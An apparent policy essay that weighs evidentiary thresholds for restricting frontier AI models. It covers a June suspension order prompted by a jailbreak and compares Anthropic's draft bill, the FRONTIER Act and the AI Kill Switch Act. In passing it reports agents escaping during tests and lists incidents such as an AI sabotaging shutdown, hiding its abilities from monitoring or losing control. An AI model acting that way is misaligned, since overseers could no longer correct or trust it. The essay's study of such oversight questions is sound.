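A regulator can err by restricting a harmless model or by failing to restrict a dangerous one. How much evidence it should demand depends on how much harm each mistake would do, and a simple formula makes the comparison explicit.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *C* be the cost of restricting the model, including lost sales and the disruption to people who rely on it. *H* is the harm that would follow if the danger is real and nobody acts. *f* is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and *p* is the probability that the danger is real. The restriction costs *C* in any case, and on average it prevents harm worth *p* × *f* × *H*. It is worthwhile when

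*p* > *C* / (*fH*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that restricting a model would cost $0.5 billion and the feared attack would do $50 billion of damage. If the restriction would prevent all of the damage, officials should act once the probability of the attack exceeds 1%. But if rival models offer the same help, most attackers would switch to those, and the restriction might prevent only a tenth of the damage, which would raise the threshold to 10%. If it would prevent less than 1% of the damage, no evidence could justify it, because it would cost more than it saved even if the attack were certain.

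The probability in the formula is the probability of the harm, which can be far lower than the probability that a jailbreak works. Testers might be certain that a technique gets past a model's safeguards, but see only a 20% chance that it unlocks a capability that weaker models lack. If it does, they might estimate a 4% chance that somebody carries out the $50 billion attack before the developer fixes the problem. The probability of the harm is then 0.8%, slightly below even the lower threshold.

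Civil courts use a "more likely than not" test, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. The formula gives the same threshold when *C* is half of *fH*, which means a needless restriction does as much harm as a missed one. That is a fair assumption when two neighbours dispute a debt, since wrongly losing a dollar hurts either of them about equally. It doesn't suit a model that might help somebody start a pandemic, because a missed restriction could then do far more harm than a needless one.

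A low threshold means many false alarms. If officials always acted at exactly 1%, about 99 of every 100 restrictions would be unnecessary. The hundred restrictions would cost $50 billion in total and the one that was needed would save $50 billion, so by this calculation the policy breaks even. But developers would learn to keep quiet about risks, and the public would stop believing the warnings. Those losses belong in *C* too, though nobody knows how to estimate them in dollars.

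The formula is least reliable when *H* is a guess. If an official raises *H* to $5 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and almost any alarming story would justify a ban. Officials can limit this by basing every figure on one specific attack and describing what the attacker gets from the model, what else he could use, and how the attack would cause the damage. They should try just as hard to imagine the harm that the restriction itself might do.

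### What defenders lost in June

Security experts made that last point in their open letter against the June order. The order left the people who protect software without Fable 5 for almost three weeks and without Mythos 5 for at least two.

The loss to defenders adds to *C* and can also reduce *f*. Keeping a strong model from attackers prevents some attacks, but if the restriction also keeps defenders from finding and repairing flaws, other attacks succeed that would have failed. When the second effect is larger, *f* is negative and the restriction reduces overall safety. This was a real possibility in June, because the order left weaker models available, and the hackers in Anthropic's misuse reports had all used weaker models.

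Many people who defend software for a living want the best tools, so their letter is also evidence from an interested party. A count of the repairs their organisations postponed would be harder to dismiss, but it would still understate the loss because nobody can identify the flaws a missing tool would have found.

### Waiting, pausing and permanent measures

Officials can often wait a few days for better evidence, or switch a model off only until it arrives. In this example, *C* and *H* are the same as before, the restriction prevents all of the harm, and the probability of danger is 5%. A three-day test will show for certain whether the danger is real, and a three-day pause costs $0.08 billion. The table gives the average net benefit of each choice, compared with doing nothing.

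| Choice | If 3% of the harm would come within three days | If 30% of it would |
|---|---|---|
| Impose the full restriction now | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Leave the model on, test, then decide | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Pause the model, test, then decide | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |

Waiting avoids a needless restriction in 19 cases out of 20, but leaves the public exposed for three days. With these figures, waiting is better than an immediate restriction if less than 19% of the harm would occur during those three days. The pause does well in both columns because it causes little loss and nobody is exposed during the test.

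Pauses are less attractive in practice. Customers who discover that a product can become unavailable without warning may leave for good, so a three-day pause could do nearly as much harm as a three-month one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the June order permanently damaged relations with US allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. Pauses also tend to outlast the test that justified them. Anthropic had its comparison with other models within days, yet Fable 5 stayed off until July. An order that expires unless officials renew it on fresh evidence would reduce this problem.

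Nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the parameters, so a pause after that point is useless. Officials who could safely wait for more evidence about a model that runs on its developer's servers may have to decide about an open-weight model before its release, with whatever evidence they have. They should therefore accept weaker evidence for delaying the release, which gives them time to run tests. They need much stronger evidence to ban publication permanently, because a ban gives up the model's benefits for good.

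The case for restricting closed models also weakens over time. Rivals catch up within months, as GLM-5.3 did, so officials should count only the harm that a restriction can prevent before that happens.

### Precaution and evidence-led policy

Some researchers think that insisting on good evidence is also risky. The International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI can improve so quickly that governments have to consider acting before they know much about a risk. Measures taken early may prove useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for proof may not get it until a disaster happens.

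Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research partly to delay regulation. They also argue that a high evidentiary standard leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They want the first rules to produce evidence by making risks easier to identify and study, and they set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so. They do not conclude that governments should restrict models on weak evidence.

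*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) starts from the opposite position. It argues that policy should follow credible evidence and that governments should help produce it faster, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers. The two sides therefore agree on much of what a legislature should do first, but they differ on what an official should do when a worrying report arrives before the research exists.

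The strength of evidence required before restricting a model should depend on how long the missing evidence would take to get. In June, it was reasonable to insist on a comparison with other models because that would have taken only a day or two. Evidence about biological weapons takes so long to get that an official who insisted on a laboratory trial before acting would always be too late. The tobacco comparison is therefore fair for biology, but rather unfair to someone who asks for a two-day test of a cyber jailbreak.

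### Proof of safety before release

Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, has suggested something like drug approval for AI, in which developers would have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. This would shift the burden of proof to the company that holds the records, giving it a strong reason to produce them.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A drug's effect doesn't depend on the user's ingenuity, but a model's safeguards have to withstand people who are trying to defeat them. An approval body would therefore have to decide what failure rate it could accept, which US law currently leaves open. Drug trials also take years, whereas new models can follow within months, as when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November.

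Approval also delays every model, including the harmless ones. If ten new models a year each lost $0.5 billion to a delay, the total cost would be $5 billion. Preventing a $50 billion disaster would justify that cost only if the yearly chance of one were above 10%, ten times the threshold for restricting a single suspect model. The figures are invented, but delaying every model does take a larger risk to justify than restricting one, which is why someone can support emergency orders and oppose approval. Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* also includes the common objections that approval would raise barriers to new companies and concentrate power in regulators.

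According to *Leviathan Waking*, the executive order of 2 June says that it does not authorise a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement for new models. The essay argues that Anthropic should therefore have felt free to release Fable 5 without explicit approval, but ten days after the order, the company needed a licence.

*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that this may lead to something far worse than drug-style approval. There is a good case for that view, because a drug company knows in advance which trials it has to run and gets written reasons if the agency refuses approval. Anthropic's product, by contrast, was already on sale when the company received a letter that gave no details.

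### Limits on official power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the process more than to the conclusion. It calls the government's justifications for the June order "questionable" and says the shortage of known facts is a troubling sign for the rule of law. It argues that Congress should pass a framework because people with great power over AI face few effective constraints.

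The formula assumes that whoever estimates *p* is trying to get it right. In June the estimate came from an administration that was already in a dispute with the same company. Whether or not the dispute affected the estimate, a procedure that works only when officials are impartial is weak. Requiring officials to write down the evidence and show it to someone else delays action by a day or two in an emergency, but it protects against both bad motives and honest mistakes.

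### Three proposals before Congress

Three legislative texts divide that work differently. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month. Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Late in the summer, LegiScan's *US HB9925* and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the two House bills as pending in committee.

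| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A present or impending risk on the same scale | An incident that has already occurred outside testing |
| Decider | A federal judge in Washington, D.C. | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary |
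| Burden | Commerce has to persuade the judge | Commerce has to show "adequate evidence" if the developer asks for a hearing | Homeland Security has to determine that an incident occurred, by no stated standard |
| Appeal | Presumably the usual appeal to a higher court | A hearing at Commerce, then the courts once the order is final | Reconsideration by the department, then a federal appeals court |

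### Anthropic's proposal and its leaked draft

The law that Amodei proposed in June would require third-party testing, and Anthropic's framework also asked for governments to be able to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. According to Chen's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article from the Chinese site Huxiu, the proposal would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Chen thinks only five companies currently qualify. The framework named four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

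A company spokesperson said that the leaked draft "represents the proposals" in this framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft is narrower in at least one respect, because it drops automated research as a ground for blocking a model. It also gives officials less power than the June language suggested, since they would have to ask a judge to block a model.

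Independent evaluators would examine developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains that Commerce would then present its evidence to the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

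Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

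Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, found another imbalance in the draft. It would require the judge to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public (*C* in the formula), but it does not mention the harm of leaving the model available (*fH*). A sensible judge would presumably weigh that harm anyway, since it would be the main issue in the case, but only the developer's lawyers could cite the text in support of their side.

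The evaluators are also a weak point. They would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This matters because, as Mowshowitz points out, the evaluator a developer chooses would probably be the government's only observer inside the company.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has defended the draft in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. He says the aim is to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. He argues that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse, and should act as quickly as they do in workplace safety or chemical emergencies. He also accepts that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He says the $1 billion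 and 50-casualty thresholds come from existing California law, and that it is probably time to re-evaluate them.

Mowshowitz answers that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wants officials to take the model down first and argue in court afterwards. He notes that workplace law already comes close to this, because the government can get a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer. If Anthropic's draft gave Commerce the same option, much of this disagreement would disappear, and a judge would still see the evidence within days.

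According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic promises to rewrite the part of the bill on state laws, which it calls "not precise enough". Cimino offered only to keep discussing the burden on Commerce, the part that matters most for stopping a model.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a two-stage process in which the Commerce Secretary decides whether to restrict a model. The Secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but could act without that official's agreement.

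1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a "preliminary determination" that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He needs no technical assessment at this point. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and to be heard, unless he explains in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect at once and lasts at most 45 days.
2. To go further he has to issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. This requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. If Commerce has published methods for judging such risks, he must also include an assessment that applies them. The final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only with a new finding.

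The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce has to give the developer all the information it relied on. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is close to the "reasonable basis" level and well below "more likely than not". Commerce would also judge its own case, since the Secretary appoints the hearing officer.

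Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order was issued. The developer could then go to the district court in Washington, which could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

The weak standard at the first stage is defensible because the order is temporary. A pause should let officials act on limited evidence for a few days and require more evidence to continue. But 45 days is long for an initial order, and the developer could spend most of it without an independent ruling. The bill partly compensates by letting the Secretary limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, which would make it less burdensome. He must also state what would end the order, and respond within 14 days if the developer asks him to lift it.

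"Imminent" is a weaker requirement in this bill than it seems. The bill defines it as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk, rather than the harm, to be present or impending. A model on sale today could pose a present risk of an attack that nobody expects for years. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the bill does not say how probable a disaster must be to meet that test. Even if Commerce proved beyond any doubt that a 2% risk existed, a judge would still have to decide whether 2% is material.

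The emergency orders have no test that weighs a model's benefits against its risks, but another part of the bill comes closer to the formula. The government would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. These organisations would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both.

The fixed thresholds in this bill and in Anthropic's draft conflict with any weighing of costs. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of causing $900 million of damage in an attack that injures nobody. If restricting it would cost $500 million and prevent the whole attack, the formula recommends restriction at any probability above 56%. Neither text would allow this, because the damage is below $1 billion. Chen notes that no AI safety incident disclosed by mid-October would have met the threshold in Anthropic's draft.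 The Binance theft later that month was large enough, but AI's known role in it was small.

The essay *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* makes a related complaint, that the government would learn about many events but could act only on large ones. Developers would have to report events such as unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. This gap between reporting and acting is easier to defend than the fixed sum, because reports take little effort and can help the government decide what to test.

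### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large developers keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a model down. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a developer to use it, but only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

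- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The damage thresholds here are a fifth and a tenth of those in the other two texts, but somebody must already have suffered the damage. Anyone worried about the evidence dilemma would object to this, at least for misuse, because the government would have to wait for harm before acting. The other three kinds of incident require no damage, so the government could act early on a model that resists its operators.

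*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes the power to issue orders more broadly than the bill's text does, as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill only in a passage on what shutdown tools regulators should consider requiring, which is separate from the passage on orders.

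A developer would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the department did not answer within five days. The developer could also appeal the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Under the bill, a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and there is no provision for suspending it during an appeal. The order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill sets no standard of proof for deciding whether an incident occurred. The missing standard matters most for "hiding its intentions", which is much harder to establish than ten deaths.

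The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's website, uses the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic as its main argument for the bill. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so the developers could argue that the bill does not cover the events that inspired it. The government could answer that a test ends when the system attacks a stranger's computers, and the drafters should write that into the bill.

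The definition of lost control, by contrast, is too broad. A jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, so the bill, read literally, might let the government shut down a model after any successful jailbreak outside a test, however trivial. The sponsors almost certainly did not mean that, since every frontier model would qualify.

### June under each test

The formula's answer for June depends on what officials thought the jailbreak did. If the jailbreak only produced what Amazon's researchers obtained, and other models could match that, *f* was close to zero and no restriction was worthwhile. If it unlocked the full hacking ability of a Mythos-class model, *f* was much higher and a probability of a few per cent might have been enough to justify a restriction. Until someone tests which is true, the formula supports a short pause or a limit on the affected kind of request,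 but gives little support to an order with no end date.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have gone to a judge on 12 June with a report about known and planted flaws and an NSA opinion that the judge didn't have to defer to. Anthropic could have responded with its comparison tests. The government would probably have lost, unless the NSA had found something that officials have not disclosed. The models would have stayed online while the judge considered the case.

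Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have switched off both models the same evening. Amazon's report might have been enough for a preliminary determination, because the bill covers help with a "cyber weapon", including help to a human attacker, which California's SB 53 mostly leaves out. Anthropic would have replied that the bill covers only help that is "not publicly available", and that other public models offered the same help. The bill excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the source is not another AI model of this kind. Its phrase about help has no such limit, so a court might have to decide whether help from a rival's model counts as publicly available.

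Under the bill, the order would at least have had to describe the danger with "reasonable particularity" and specify what would end it, which the June letter did not do. Anthropic would have had until 22 June to ask for a hearing and could have seen the evidence behind the order, presumably including the NSA's. But Commerce would have had until 22 July to rule, and the provisional order could have run until 27 July. The actual suspension ended on 30 June, so under the bill Anthropic would have had a better explanation but might well have spent the same 18 days offline.

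The Kill Switch Act would not have supported an order unless a court read "lost control" literally. Nobody had reported deaths or damage, and Amazon's researchers appear to have found the jailbreak in structured testing.

It is less certain that any of the three proposals would have prevented the letter Commerce sent. The Kill Switch Act would not change export controls. Press accounts say Anthropic's draft would bar any other agency from suspending a model. But Cimino says it would not replace export controls, and he reads it as letting the government send the same letter without going to a judge. The FRONTIER Act, the strictest of the three, would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over an order that bypassed it. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by foreign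 military intelligence, so government lawyers would say it rested on a different ground. Anthropic could then have quoted the officials who said publicly that the reason was a jailbreak.
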